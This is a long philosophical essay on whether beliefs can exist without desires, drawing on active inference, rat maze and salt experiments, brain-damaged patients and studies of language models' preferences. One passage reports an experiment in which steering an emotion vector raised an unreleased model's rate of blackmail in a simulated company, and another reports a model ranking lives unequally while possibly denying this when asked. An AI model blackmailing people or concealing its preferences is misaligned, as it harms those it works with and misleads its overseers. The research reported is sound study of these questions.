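If C were an ordinary belief, the agent in the blue world would have contradictory beliefs. It would be almost certain, based on A, that it will see blue, and 90% confident, based on C, that it will see red. If C is a desire, there is no contradiction, because it is normal to expect one thing and want another. In the standard models, a lifetime of seeing only blue doesn't count against C. It should if C is a belief about what creatures of this kind *usually* see, as a defender could claim.

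Others who work with these models had already reached a similar conclusion. Junker and colleagues report that Ryan Smith and his co-authors, in *Synthese* in 2022, identified terms in expected free energy that function like desires in everyday psychology, in that the world has to fit them. Junker and colleagues go further by asking how an agent could learn what to want and arguing that this learning can't be Bayesian.

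The remaining argument for doing without desires appeals to the *free energy principle*, Friston's claim that anything that keeps itself in existence will appear to predict its surroundings and minimise the error. He and some others think this implies a "desert landscape" view of the mind, on which there are strictly no goals or rewards. Junker and colleagues distinguish two ways of reading the principle. On the first, it describes a mechanism that every such thing contains, and if that mechanism excluded desires, there would be none. On the second, it means only that we can describe every such thing *as if* it minimised free energy. The second reading is easier to accept, but it applies to oil drops as well as people, so it can't settle whether people have desires. Klein similarly thinks that the principle may avoid the dark room problem only by becoming a highly idealised model that is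 not literally true of anything.

Friston now seems to accept something like the Humean reading. In 2011 he and his colleagues wrote that active inference does not invoke "desired consequences". But Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Friston, write in *Active Inference* that active inference "explicitly preserves" the structure of belief and desire, and they cite Junker and colleagues in discussing the question. They treat the agent's estimates of its situation as its beliefs and its preferred outcomes as its desires. They still describe preferences mathematically as prior probabilities, but no longer take this to show that preferences are a kind of belief.

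*On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (2025) proposes that C should also cover an agent's preferences about its own beliefs. For example, a man who prefers to believe that he is a good driver would need more evidence than usual to change his mind. If people are like this, their beliefs depend on more than evidence, and it is harder to distinguish belief from desire by how each changes. But the proposal still needs the distinction, because the man's wish to believe that he drives well is different from the belief itself.

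### An agent with no preferred outcomes

A modeller can also make C flat, so that every outcome is equally preferred. *Cognitive behavior emerging in mechanical systems through reservoir encoding and active inference* (2026) does this for part of a system that controls mechanical structures. In one case study, the system prefers strong signals from the sensors on a beam, because its task is to make the beam bend as much as possible. It has no preferences about another set of observations, which it uses only to work out its situation. This is a good example of a neutral representation, but the system still has preferences about other things.

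If C is flat for everything, the agent still acts. With *n* equally preferred outcomes, the two parts of the score combine into a simple formula:

expected free energy = ln *n* − the information that the agent expects to gain

Since ln *n* is the same for every plan, the agent favours whichever plan will let it learn most about its situation. It would still choose the corridor with the two ordinary rooms over the one with the broken lamp, although it does not care whether it sees red or blue. In my terms, it has an epistemic desire but no preferences about how the world turns out.

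The agent moves in this case because the rule for scoring plans favours information. Without that part of the rule, its beliefs about what it would learn would leave it where it was, so the case is not a counterexample to inertness, even though nothing in C moves the agent. If a modeller reversed the sign of that part of the rule, the same beliefs would send the agent to the room with the broken lamp. Its desire to know is therefore a part of the model separate from its beliefs, even though no matrix contains it.

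Wilson and colleagues use a small maze to show how this desire works alongside others. One side has cheese and the other an electric shock, but the agent doesn't know which is which. It can go left or right, where it then has to stay, or down to a cue that shows where the cheese is. The agent plans only one step ahead, so it can't foresee that the cue will help it reach the cheese. It visits the cue anyway, because learning the cheese's location lowers the score in itself.

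They then suggest changing the rule so that the agent seeks information only about things it has preferences over. An agent with a flat C would then have no reason to explore, much like Hume's creature that is indifferent to both causes and effects. It could still revise its estimates in response to any signals that reached it, because that process uses A and B but not C. Both rules are mathematically possible, so we can't determine from the models whether human curiosity depends on caring about something else. We also can't determine from them whether the brain stores knowledge separately from desires. For that, we need experiments that change one and leave the other alone.

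## What do experiments show about knowing without wanting?

In 1929, the psychologist Hugh Blodgett ran hungry rats through a maze once a day. One group found food at the end from the first day, and its errors fell steadily. Another group found no food there for six days and ate later, in a different cage. These rats kept wandering into dead ends. On the seventh day they found food at the end of the maze, and on the eighth they made about as few errors as the rats that had eaten there from the start.

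Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik got a similar result in 1930 with a longer maze of fourteen junctions. *Tell me why* describes their three groups of rats. One found food from the start and improved over time, one never found any and improved little, and one found food only from the eleventh day. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* shows that by day 12 the last group was doing as well as the rats that had always found food. A rat can hardly learn which way to turn at fourteen junctions from a single meal, so these rats must have learnt much of the route during the ten days without food. Psychologists call this *latent learning*.

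The result was hard to reconcile with stimulus-response theory, which dominated psychology at the time. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* explains that the theory's supporters compared the brain to a telephone switchboard, in which experience strengthens the connections between incoming signals and outgoing movements. If only food strengthens these connections, a rat that finds no food should learn nothing.

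Latent learning supports inertness. On day 10 the rats already knew, more or less, how to reach the end quickly, but they used this knowledge only once there was something they wanted there. To show latent learning, a rat only has to know which turn leads to which passage. It doesn't need a map of the maze in its head, which Tolman came to think rats had. His best-known evidence for maps was that rats seemed to find a shortcut in a maze shaped like a sunburst, but Duvelle and Grieves report in *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* that this finding replicates poorly. *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* (Delmore, 2025) also disputes the usual view that Tolman's famous paper on maps broke with behaviourism.

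The experiment is much weaker evidence for desire-free thinking, because the unfed rats still had desires. They were hungry, they may have been curious, and *Tell me why* notes that getting out of the maze was itself a small reward. In *Behaviorism, Latent Learning, and Cognitive Maps*, Jensen (2006) reviewed 48 psychology textbooks and identified as an error the claim that these experiments prove unequivocally that learning needs no reinforcement. What a rat learns also depends on where it goes, which depends on what it wants. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* models the effect of the rat's movements with a representation that stores which places tend to follow which, given how the animal has been moving, separately from how good each place is. Although the rats learnt the route without wanting food from that box, nobody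 has shown that they learnt it without wanting anything.

### A food the rat no longer wants

Blodgett and Tolman gave their rats something new to want, whereas in 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson made rats stop wanting a food they already liked. Their hungry rats pressed a lever for one kind of food pellet and received another kind regardless of what they did. Then, while the lever was out of reach, the experimenters made some of the rats ill after they ate the earned pellets and the others ill after they ate the free ones. When the lever was returned, the rats that had come to dislike the earned pellets pressed it less than the others did.

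No pellets arrived during this test, so the rats could not discover that pressing now produced something nasty. They had to combine their existing knowledge that pressing brings these pellets with their new dislike of them. General queasiness doesn't explain the difference, because both groups had been ill.

This experiment comes close to changing a desire without changing a belief. An opponent could reply that the rats came to believe the pellets were poisonous, much as the thirsty woman learnt that her water was contaminated, and the experiment can't exclude this. But people who come to dislike a food in the same way often can't bring themselves to eat it even when they know that a stomach bug made them ill. If rats are at all like us, their dislike doesn't depend on a belief about poison.

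Long training changes the result. Adams reported in 1982 that rats that had made 100 rewarded lever presses pressed less after he made them averse to the food, but rats that had made 500 kept pressing about as much as before. They seemed to have acquired a habit that no longer depended on wanting the pellets. This effect may not carry over easily to people, since in 2018 de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce habits in people through long training.

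A rat that presses a lever for food it doesn't want is acting without a desire for the result. This isn't a counterexample to inertness, because the rat's belief that pressing brings pellets doesn't explain the pressing either. If the belief explained it, spoiling the pellets should have made a difference. The sight of the lever probably triggers the movement directly, so the habit is behaviour without a goal. Such habits show that belief and desire together don't explain everything an animal has learnt to do.

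### Wanting salt before tasting it

The clearest separation of information from motivation comes from an experiment on salt. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, fitted twelve rats with tubes that delivered liquid into their mouths. Whenever one lever slid out of the wall, accompanied by a particular sound, the rat got a dose of salt solution three times as strong as seawater. A lever on the opposite wall was followed by sugar, and a third lever by nothing. The rats didn't have to press anything. After at least fifty pairings, they nibbled the sugar lever and turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall.

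The researchers then gave the rats drugs that mimic a severe sodium shortage, which the rats had never experienced. The next day the salt lever appeared again, but without salt. The first time it appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it, and they pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Most also began to lick their paws or stick out their tongues, as rats do when something tastes good. Their response to the sugar lever didn't change, and they still ignored the lever that was followed by nothing. After the rats had unlimited salt for several days, the salt lever attracted them much less.

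None of the rats had ever tasted this solution as anything but disgusting, so they could not have learnt from experience that they would now enjoy it. What they had learnt about the lever was the same as two days earlier, but they had gone from avoiding it to seeking it out. Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a model that, leaving out later rewards, amounts to this:

pull of the cue now = its learned value + log κ

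Here κ (kappa) reflects the state of the brain and body. In the normal state κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the cue keeps its learned value. If that value is −2 and the shortage raises log κ to 5, the cue's pull becomes +3. κ has to apply specifically to salt, because a general boost would also have made the lever that predicted nothing attractive. So the rats must have remembered *what* the lever predicted as well as how unpleasant it had been. Robinson and Berridge similarly distinguish a sensory memory of saltiness from a memory of its value.

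That memory of saltiness is a good candidate for a neutral representation, and the experiment is strong evidence for independence, at least in rats. Someone who thinks desires are beliefs about value could reply that the rats now believed salt was good, but they had no new evidence about salt. They may have sensed that something was wrong, as in thirst, but they had no reason from experience to connect this with the lever. The connection presumably came from evolution. A state that reverses when the body changes, without any evidence about its object, behaves more like a desire than a belief.

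The rats weren't reasoning about how to get salt, though, since nibbling a metal lever never produced any. Robinson and Berridge contrast their result with earlier studies in which rats had to perform an action to obtain salt. In some, rats in need of sodium didn't perform the action until they had tasted salt in that state and found that they liked it. Other studies found that a shortage made rats press a lever at once if they had learnt to associate that lever with salt. One explanation is that a cue can attract an animal directly, whereas choosing a means requires a memory of how good the outcome is. An animal with a bodily need and a belief about what will satisfy it may therefore still have to learn that it wants the thing before it will act.

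### Schroeder on the reward system

In other rats, Robinson and Berridge found that several areas of the brain's reward system were especially active when the rats encountered the salt lever while short of salt. Timothy Schroeder, who identifies desire with a role in reward learning, thinks that facts about this system count against the view that beliefs motivate by themselves. In his chapter of Lauria and Deonna's collection, he argues mainly against T. M. Scanlon, who holds that people act intentionally only because they judge that they have reasons to.

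Schroeder asks what happens in the brain when someone walks into her office, sees a new book and picks it up. Seeing the book readies several movements at once, such as reaching for it and saying "book". The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, hold all these movements back by default and release one in response to two inputs. One comes from the areas that deal with perception and thought, and the other is a dopamine signal from the reward system, which rises when things go better than expected. If Scanlon is right, it seems the first input should be enough to release a movement.

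Perception or thought could produce movement without help from reward in two ways. It could overpower the basal ganglia, which is roughly what happens in Tourette syndrome, when people make sudden movements or sounds that they experience as involuntary. Or the basal ganglia could respond to a thought in a fixed way, regardless of the reward signal. Schroeder identifies this second way with habit, and it would explain the rats that went on pressing for spoiled food. He points out that ordinary intentional action is neither a tic nor a habit. If the dopamine signal is missing altogether, as in the most extreme Parkinson's disease, the person can't move at all.

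Scanlon could say that the reward signal *is* a judgement about reasons. Schroeder replies that people with Parkinson's lose the cells that send the signal but don't change their minds about what they have reason to do. This is convincing, but the same patients presumably still *want* to get out of their chairs, so the signal can't be desire either. Schroeder's own view avoids this problem because he takes a desire to be a representation with the right connections to the reward system, and the disease damages only that system's output. But Scanlon could then say that a judgement about reasons is a thought with those connections. Schroeder answers that the taste of a mango can trigger the reward system and make someone reach for another slice without any judgement about reasons.

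This refutes the claim that every action comes from a judgement, unless Scanlon denies that reaching for the mango is an action. Some judgements might still motivate by themselves. A judgement that one ought to visit a neighbour might be connected to the reward system by its nature, while the taste of mango is connected only by luck. The salt experiment makes this less likely, because it shows a representation keeping its content while the brain's response to it reverses. But representing saltiness is very different from judging that one has a duty, so the result may not apply to both.

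The role of dopamine is also more complicated than Schroeder's argument suggests. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, part of the reward system, had no effect on rats' appetite for salt, although shutting down the area reduced their motivation. Schroeder's argument concerns a different dopamine pathway, to the parts of the basal ganglia that control movement, so this result doesn't directly refute it, but it does suggest that wanting something can't simply be a matter of dopamine in one place.

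Schroeder also describes an experiment that bears on thinking. People guessed whether an arbitrary picture meant rain or shine, and learnt after each guess whether they were right. Those with severe amnesia improved almost as fast as healthy people, even though they couldn't remember doing the task. Those with Parkinson's remembered the task well but did hardly better than chance. So people can apparently remember what happened without a normal reward signal, but they seem to need one to learn from it how to guess well.

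### Minds that wait for a question

Some people with damage to the basal ganglia on both sides of the brain seem to stop thinking unless someone prompts them. The French neurologist Dominique Laplane described the condition in the 1980s, and doctors call it *auto-activation deficit* or loss of psychic self-activation. One of his first patients had brain damage after a wasp sting. His intelligence was normal, but he could spend hours doing nothing without getting bored, and said his mind was empty.

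According to *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, such patients hardly speak or move unprompted, lose interest in what they used to enjoy and report a "mental emptiness". External stimulation temporarily reverses this, and some patients show no loss of intellectual ability. *Exploration Deficits Under Ecological Conditions as a Marker of Apathy* reports that they tend to stay in the same place all day.

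At first sight, this supports the view that desire drives thought, since when these people lose their drive, their thinking stops too. But it also suggests that knowledge can persist without desire. A patient who has sat in silence all morning can still answer a geography question at lunchtime, so she presumably knew the answer all along, even while doing little that would use what she knows.

These patients may not have lost their desires. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* describes a related condition, adynamia, in which people often talk about their plans and know what they want to do but can't get started. In *Disconnecting force from money* (2008), Schmidt and colleagues asked patients with auto-activation deficit to squeeze a handgrip. The patients squeezed harder when told to but not when there was more money to win, although they still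 responded emotionally to the larger sums. They seemed to value the money but could not turn this into effort.

A study of a form of dementia that affects the frontal lobes has the same ambiguity. The researchers stocked a room with each patient's favourite food, drinks, magazines and music, but the patients explored it very little. They may no longer have valued these things, or they may have valued them but been unable to act on it. *Exploration Deficits* considers both explanations, and the patients' inactivity is compatible with either.

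If auto-activation deficit is mainly a failure to start, it shows that thinking and acting may depend on a common starting mechanism, not that thinking requires desire. Schroeder mentions people with temporary injuries further along the same system, in areas that prepare movements, who later said they'd had no impulse to act or even to think. One said she hadn't spoken because "I had nothing to say". She seems to have had no thoughts to express, but we can't tell whether that was because she wanted nothing.

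The thinking that these patients do when prompted is just as hard to interpret. Suppose a nurse asks one of them what 17 times 6 is, and he works it out. Green would say that the question gave him a desire to answer. But the question might have set off the calculation directly, as the smell of smoke sets off the thought of fire. His silence afterwards is consistent with both explanations. Some patients also develop compulsions, such as counting in their heads, for no purpose they can name. A compulsion may count as a desire in the broad sense, but it is hardly the desire to understand that Green found in all thought. So there is some evidence that people need desire, or something closely connected with it, to start thinking unprompted, but little that they need it to continue or that it is part of the thinking itself.

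### Knowing what is right after brain damage

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead and above the eyes, helps connect emotion with decisions. The best-known patient with damage there is EVR, an accountant who had a brain tumour removed at 35. His intelligence remained well above average, but he lost jobs, went bankrupt and could spend hours choosing a restaurant. When researchers questioned him about moral dilemmas, he reasoned at least as well as most people.

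Adina Roskies argued in 2003 that such patients refute *internalism*, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is at least somewhat motivated to do it. The patients use moral words correctly and reason well about right and wrong, so she thinks they make genuine moral judgements. They also seem to have kept the moral beliefs they held before the damage. But they often fail to act accordingly, and unlike most people they don't sweat slightly when they see disturbing pictures. Roskies takes this missing response as a sign that they lack motivation. If she is right, they are real examples of the listless person philosophers had imagined, and they support independence for moral beliefs.

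Jeanette Kennett and Cordelia Fine replied in 2008 that the evidence doesn't show this. The interviews tested what patients thought people should do in hypothetical cases, such as whether a man may steal a drug to save his wife. Internalism is most plausible for a person's judgement about what *she* ought to do here and now, and nobody had shown that the patients made such judgements without being motivated by them. EVR's disasters also look more like bad planning than indifference to right and wrong.

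Kennett and Fine seem right about the evidence. A weak skin response to a picture is a poor measure of whether someone wants to keep a promise. In the original study, the response tended to return when the experimenters asked patients to describe the pictures, so the patients had not simply lost the ability to react. But Kennett and Fine defend internalism only for judgements about one's own present situation, and they accept that people can have many other moral beliefs without being moved. Even if Roskies were right, it would not follow that moral beliefs are inert, just as it did not follow from the case of the listless person.

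Damage in infancy has different effects. In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults whose injuries to this region occurred before they were sixteen months old. They behaved much worse than EVR and also reasoned poorly about moral questions. Two patients are weak evidence, but the finding fits the idea that people need certain emotional responses to *learn* moral concepts and can keep the concepts if they lose the responses later.

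### Does feeling come before seeing?

In all these studies, information and motivation seem to separate after the brain has worked out what is in front of it. Lisa Feldman Barrett and Moshe Bar argued in *See it with feeling* (2009) that the two are combined from the start of perception. On their view, the brain roughly guesses what an object is before it has finished recognising it, and this guess includes how the person has felt about similar things in the past. Someone who glimpses a curved shape in the grass would therefore start to feel afraid while still working out that it is a snake.

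*Are visual impairments responsible for emotion decoding deficits in alcohol-dependence?* describes the proposed route, in which blurry visual information quickly reaches the orbitofrontal cortex, which overlaps with the region damaged in EVR. Part of this area estimates whether the object matters and prepares the body to respond, while the brain uses an early guess about the object to help the visual areas identify it. *The predictive mind and the experience of visual art work* goes further, concluding that conscious perceptions are intrinsically filled with affective value. If so, a person could never see anything in a wholly neutral way.

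Later evidence supports the weaker claim that feeling influences perception early. In *Internal valence modulates the speed of object recognition* (2017), Panichello, Kveraga and colleagues, including Barrett and Bar, put people in a pleasant or an unpleasant mood, recorded their brain activity while they identified objects, and found that mood affected how fast they did so. *Seeing Through Feeling*, a 2026 review, treats emotion as part of the process by which the brain predicts what it will see. But Chaz Firestone and Brian Scholl argued in 2016 that most reported effects of desire and emotion on perception are really effects on attention, memory or what people say they see.

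A difference in speed also doesn't establish the strong claim. If a woman recognises a chair slightly faster in one mood than in another, she sees a chair both times, and the feeling need not be part of what she sees. To show that it is, researchers would have to find that removing the feeling also removed the ability to recognise the object. EVR's case counts against the claim, because he could still tell what was in the pictures that didn't move him.

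Conwell, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *The perceptual primacy of feeling*, used computer vision systems, which have no bodies or moods, to predict how people would feel about images. The systems' representations explained most of the variation in people's responses. This suggests that much of the information behind a feeling is present in a description of what the image looks like, and that something can compute that description without liking or disliking what the image shows. It doesn't mean that the systems felt anything, or that people's feelings are nothing more than perception.

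## Do language models have beliefs without desires?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, look like good candidates for minds with beliefs but no desires. A chatbot can explain why the body needs salt, though it has never needed salt. But it also refuses some requests, and it usually picks one when a researcher asks which of two outcomes it prefers.

Developers train these models in two stages. In the first, *pretraining*, they give a large network of artificial neurons a vast amount of text, most of it written by people, and have it estimate the probability of each possible next *token*, a word or part of a word. An automatic procedure then adjusts the network slightly so that it gives the actual next token a higher probability. The resulting model can continue a recipe, a sermon or a quarrel. In the second stage, *post-training*, developers train it to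 write the replies of one character, usually a helpful assistant. People or other models rate the replies, and the procedure makes replies like the highly rated ones more likely. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), a study from Claude's developer Anthropic, compares the trained model to an author writing about someone in a novel.

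### What each stage adds

*Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) points out that a language model, in the strict sense, is a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns probabilities for the next one. It does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system, such as a chatbot. This makes it hard to find a desire in a model that has only had pretraining, at least on a theory like Stalnaker's, which ties desires to dispositions to act. The most likely candidate is a desire to predict correctly, since training favoured correct predictions. But a forecaster who wanted to be right might choose easy questions or interfere to make her forecasts come true, whereas the model just returns probabilities for whatever text it receives. If the model has no desires, then on Stalnaker's theory it has no beliefs in any useful sense either.

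Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett held, roughly, that something has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it makes rational sense of its behaviour. A pretrained model is a poor candidate on this theory too. It will continue a flat-earther's pamphlet as fluently as a geology textbook, and the beliefs and desires that would explain one text would not explain the other.

A language model has a stronger claim to beliefs under theories that consider its internal states. Jerry Fodor's 1987 version requires states that have content, cause things, and largely obey the generalisations of everyday psychology. If a single internal state makes the model treat Paris as a French city in timetables, quizzes and love letters, that range of uses is a good reason to call the state a description. But in everyday psychology, beliefs also combine with desires to produce actions, and so far the model has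 no desires.

It is also unclear what the state represents. Training favoured it because it helped to predict what people would write, and it would have helped just as much if they had all been wrong about Paris. On Millikan's theory, it may therefore represent something about texts rather than about Paris. Someone who thinks it represents Paris could reply that people write that Paris is in France because it is, but Millikan's theory uses the least detailed explanation of past success, and that explanation may not need to mention the city.

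Feedback strengthens the case for beliefs because raters prefer answers that are true, or that they think are true, which connects the model's states to the world outside its texts. It also strengthens the case for desires. Someone who asks a chatbot the way to the station gets directions, and if she adds that she uses a wheelchair, she gets a route without steps. The reply changes but still serves the same outcome, which is roughly what Ward requires of a directive representation. On the theories of Stalnaker, Davidson and Dennett, then, the training that makes it plausible to attribute beliefs to a model does the same for a desire to help.

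The implications of Schroeder's theory are less clear. Feedback training is a kind of learning from reward, but the ratings come from outside the model, and for Schroeder a desire is one of the creature's own representations. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, treat internal representations and dispositions to act as separate aspects of having a mind. A pretrained model might have the representations without the dispositions, so it is the best candidate for belief without desire, provided that having the right representations is enough for belief.

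### Goals in a text file

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that *language agents*, programs that add memory and planning to a language model, have both beliefs and desires. Their main example dates from 2023, when Park and colleagues filled a simulated town called Smallville with characters run by GPT-3.5. Each character had a file in plain English that described its job, relationships and goals. The program added the character's observations to the file, then had the model pick out the important ones, draw general conclusions and plan the next day. One character, whose goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and worked their answers into its plans.

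Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini count a sentence in the file as a belief if it describes the town, and as a desire if it begins "You desire that". These sentences have content and affect what the character does, more or less as everyday psychology would predict, so they meet Fodor's conditions. The character is also disposed to bring the party about, and it would be hard to explain its many conversations without that goal. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are more doubtful about a language model on its own, because its desires may not be stable enough to make it an agent.

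Some theories of desire imply that language agents have none. If desiring something means being disposed to take pleasure in it, a program that feels no pleasure has no desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that someone could want to do her duty without taking pleasure in it. They take the challenge from *psychofunctionalism* more seriously because language agents work so differently from people. Psychofunctionalism defines beliefs and desires by the roles that the science of human cognition assigns them. In *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, Veit objects to their further claim that language agents could have wellbeing, because he thinks wellbeing requires sentience. But something might have desires even if nothing could be good or bad for it.

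A more serious problem is that the sentences in the file may not be desires at all. "You desire a party" describes a desire, and it guides the character only because the model works out what someone with that desire would do. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss the similar case of a novelist who gives her characters beliefs and desires and reasons about how each would act. To avoid attributing minds to such characters, they suggest that a thing has no mental states of its own if we can explain its behaviour only through someone else's mental states about that behaviour. A marionette, for example, has no mental states of its own because we can explain its bow only through the puppeteer's decision to make it bow.

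This condition may exclude the party planner too. If the model has beliefs about what the planner would do next, the planner is its marionette. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini compare the model to the cerebral cortex, so they could answer that it is part of the agent and not a second mind controlling it. That reply is fair when one model runs one agent, but it is less convincing for Smallville, where the same model ran every agent.

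### Preferences that fit a formula

Researchers have studied models' own preferences mostly through forced choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 models pairs of these descriptions, asked each model which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They also swapped the order of the options, in case a model favoured whichever came first.

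They then looked for a *utility function* that fitted each model's answers. It gives every outcome an average utility μ, which is higher for outcomes the model tends to choose, and a variance σ², because its answers are not always the same. The probability of choosing x over y is then:

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between two utilities into a probability. Suppose three outcomes have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, each with a variance of 1/2. The model should choose the first over the second, and the second over the third, 84% of the time, and the first over the third 98% of the time. If the first two rates stayed the same but it chose the first over the third only half the time, no utilities would fit its answers.

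The largest models' answers fitted a single ranking well. Fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a circle, with x preferred to y, y to z and z to x. Mazeika and colleagues could also predict much of the ranking from a model's internal activity. Some of the rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, though it might deny any such preference if asked directly.

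These choices may depend on wording. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) found that models' moral preferences became inconsistent when a question was phrased in several ways. *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) cites similar instability in tests of cultural values. But Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, found that the task matters more than the phrasing. They gave five models choices either as standalone questions or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. When Llama 3.3, one of the five, compared countries, paraphrasing made a significant difference in 10% of tests and changing the task did so in 37%.

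Trhlik and colleagues also had the models choose between 50 outcomes like those in the earlier study. The broad order hardly changed, but on average 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks. For a typical pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate was about two and a half times the smallest. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other tasks.

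People's choices also depend on context, so these results do not show that the models lack preferences. But a model that chooses differently in a Reddit post may be estimating what Reddit users would like to read. Trhlik and colleagues did not try to distinguish a change in preference from a change in what the model infers about its user's expectations.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether preferred outcomes motivate models to do anything. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, and the utilities predicted about 94% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition. In the main test, each prompt promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the piece won. Other language models judged pairs of pieces without seeing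 the promises.

| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first produced the better piece |
|---|---|
| Funding for an outcome the model ranks high, rather than low | 51.2% |
| A plea to do well, rather than no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, rather than "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Funding for a harmful cause, rather than no cause | 40.5% |

The models wrote better when the prompt urged them to, but not when better writing would bring about outcomes they had ranked highly. They resemble Schmidt's patients with auto-activation deficit, who squeezed a handgrip harder on instruction but not for more money. If a ranking of outcomes influences only a model's answers about which outcome it prefers, the ranking is more like a belief about which outcome is better than like a desire. In the study by Mazeika and colleagues, the largest models named their highest-ranked option over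 60% of the time in open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, but these answers are still only stated preferences. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) found that stated preferences matched behaviour only in certain models, and better in some conditions than in others.

Zhou and Ackerman got a different result for harmful causes, which post-training had probably taught the models to avoid. The models wrote worse pieces for these causes even though nobody had asked them to. An aversion to helping with harm is therefore a better candidate for a desire than the fitted utilities are.

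### Changing a choice from the inside

Sofroniew and colleagues tried to alter Claude Sonnet 4.5's preferences directly. For each of 171 emotions, they had the model write stories about characters who felt it, averaged the model's internal activity over those stories, and subtracted the average for all the emotions. This left a pattern, or *vector*, for that emotion. They also had the model choose between pairs drawn from a list of 64 activities, and used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating chess players have. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

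Adding the "blissful" vector while the model processed the description of an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average. A chess player with that rating advantage would be expected to win about 77% of the points. Adding the "hostile" vector lowered the score by 303. But the vectors may have worked by changing the model's beliefs. If the "blissful" vector made an activity look blissful, an unchanged preference for blissful activities would explain the new choice. In the salt experiment, by contrast, the rats' information about the lever stayed the same.

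Another of their experiments is closer to the salt experiment because it did not depend on making an option look attractive. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that strengthening "desperate" and weakening "calm" raised the rate of blackmail in a simulated company from 22% to 72%, and the opposite change reduced it to zero. The Decoder reported in April 2026 that the experiment used an earlier, unreleased version of the model and the released version rarely behaves this way.

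Goldenberg and Gross think the vectors represent concepts of emotions and are not emotions. They argue partly that fear has no consistent signature in the human brain, whereas the model has a consistent vector for it. This argument is weak, since they also say that an emotion need not take any specific physical form. Their better argument is that fear narrows attention, speeds up decisions and lasts for a while, and they see no such reorganisation in the model. Sofroniew and colleagues themselves found no persistent activity corresponding to an emotional state of the assistant. The vectors tracked whichever emotion was relevant to the current words, even when it was the user's.

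But a desire requires less than an emotion. A state that made a model pursue an outcome could be a desire, like the calm desires Hume described, even if it did not reorganise anything else in the model.

### Writing about a desire and having one

A novelist can describe a miser's longing for gold without sharing it or acting on it, and she stops thinking as a miser when she stops writing. She also has desires of her own, such as finishing the book. A pretrained model that continues a miser's diary represents a longing that, as far as we can tell, nobody has. It can also switch to another character at once, but unlike the novelist, it doesn't seem to have any desires of its own.

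The comparison fits an assistant less well. If a chatbot can send emails and delete files, its character's decisions have real effects. An actor who plays a pickpocket on a real train and keeps the wallets is also stealing. If the assistant's supposed desire to help reliably leads to real help, by whatever means are available, it counts as a desire on an action-based theory, whether we attribute it to the character or to the model.

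The model might still only *believe* that its character wants to help, and write accordingly. One test, based on direction of fit, is to tell the model that the assistant no longer cares whether its answers are true. A belief about the character should change with this evidence, whereas a desire for true answers should tend to persist. Many of the preferences that Trhlik and colleagues measured shifted when only the task changed, which suggests that they were not firm desires. If the model's prediction that its character will help persisted against the evidence and kept making itself true, it would closely resemble the stubborn predictions that Clark calls desires.

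Consistency cannot replace this test, because a novelist can give her miser consistent desires that she doesn't share, and people's own desires often conflict. The models in *Utility Engineering* ranked outcomes consistently when asked for their own preferences. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) instead asked models to judge a person's preferences, such as how much the person would pay for an item, and found that no single utility function fitted the answers. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) argues that models behave robustly as though some things are good for them and others bad, but a well-written fictional character also behaves this way.

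### Haugeland on giving a damn

The philosopher John Haugeland argued in "Understanding Natural Language" (1979) that computers don't understand language because they don't give a damn. *Haugeland's understanding* (2025) interprets him through Martin Heidegger and concludes that care and the capacity to take responsibility make understanding possible. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) places Haugeland among several critics of technology influenced by Heidegger, who thought care was the fundamental character of human life.

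Suppose a dinner guest reads aloud a love letter that the host once sent her, and the room goes quiet. To understand the silence, we have to see that she has humiliated him. On a view like Haugeland's, only someone who cares how others see them can really understand this. A machine might store the fact that people dislike such treatment without grasping what is bad about it.

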